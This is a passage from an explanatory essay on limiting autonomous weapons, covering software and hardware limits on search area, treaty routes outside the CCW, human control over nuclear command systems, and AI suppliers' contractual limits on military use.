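Limits on targets, area and duration give a weapon fewer chances to make mistakes. Suppose its software wrongly selects 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and a wide search would bring it past 60 of them before it found any military vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 70 per cent. Halving the area and cutting the time to a third reduce the number of civilian vehicles to about 10 and the chance to about 18 per cent, even though the software's error rate stays the same.

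An army can impose these limits whatever its enemy does, and smaller search areas make its munitions less likely to hit its own troops. But these limits are also software settings, so a commander who has missed the target three times can double the search area for the fourth attempt without anyone outside the unit seeing the change. Limits that depend on hardware are easier to check. An inspector can use a stopwatch to confirm that a battery lasts only fifteen minutes, which restricts the flight whatever the software allows.

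### Treaties outside the consensus rule

States have avoided the CCW's consensus rule before by negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, where opposing governments could not block them. Human Rights Watch recommended the same route for autonomous weapons after the CCW talks failed in 2021. States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, where every UN member takes part and a majority can decide.

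Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. With 66 of 128 parties ready to negotiate, supporters may have a narrow majority, but several of them might hesitate to force the matter, and opponents would still take part in the conference.

Many governments are reluctant to move the talks outside the convention. South Africa wants a treaty but cautioned that several parallel forums would deepen divisions, and South Korea wanted every major state in the process. Separate talks would also give Russia and the United States an excuse to ignore the result. But the threat to leave may be the only pressure that supporters of a treaty can apply, because opponents lose nothing by delaying if they know that everyone will stay in Geneva regardless.

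The landmine ban is an encouraging precedent for writing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but several European states have recently withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia, which never joined. These states had accepted the ban while they felt safe from attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to withdraw, and face it sooner, particularly if a rival's jamming made their piloted drones useless.

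Autonomous weapons are also quicker to replace than landmines. An army that has destroyed its landmines needs years and a factory to replace them, which gives observers some warning, but it can restore deleted targeting software from a copy within hours. A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people might still make armies reluctant to use them openly and companies reluctant to sell them. Compared with a landmine ban, though, it would give a state much less assurance that its neighbour had really given the weapons up.

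### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement to keep people in charge of them needs few members. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

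Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so at least four of the six opponents must have said this. But the resolution covers more than they had promised. A government that pledges human control over the decision to launch can still automate its warning sensors and communications, whereas the resolution calls for human oversight of the whole system. It also describes this oversight as a duty until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, a goal that nuclear-armed states may not want to endorse in passing.

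António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge depends less on what rivals do than most arms control does. A government that keeps humans in charge of launching its nuclear missiles reduces the risk of accidental war even if its enemy makes no such promise, and it gives up very little unless it expects human decisions to be too slow to respond to an attack. But outsiders cannot verify that a state is keeping the pledge.

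### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can set their own limits. A contract can forbid a customer from connecting a model to weapons that choose their targets. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company may be able to detect a violation and end the service. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed such limits in 2026.

A supplier's limit on how its AI is used can take effect in weeks, while the Geneva talks have taken more than a decade. But the limit prevents a use only if every other capable supplier also refuses, and the Pentagon has agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. If each of the seven had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of all seven refusing would be about 21 per cent. A government can reduce that chance by giving the next contract to the company that objects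 least.

As more states acquire AI-controlled weapons, suppliers appear in more countries, and some of them will not restrict how their products are used. A company also cannot enforce its limits once a customer downloads an open model or uses a small recognition program that the customer's own engineers wrote. Suppliers' limits are therefore likely to matter most for large models that assist a headquarters and least for the software inside a munition.

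A company's refusal can protect people from a reckless government, but it can also leave an elected government dependent on the judgement of an unelected executive, as Ukraine found when its sea drones lost their Starlink connection. Legislators could take that decision away from both the company and the ministry by writing the limit into law. The law would then apply to every supplier in the country, but not to those abroad.
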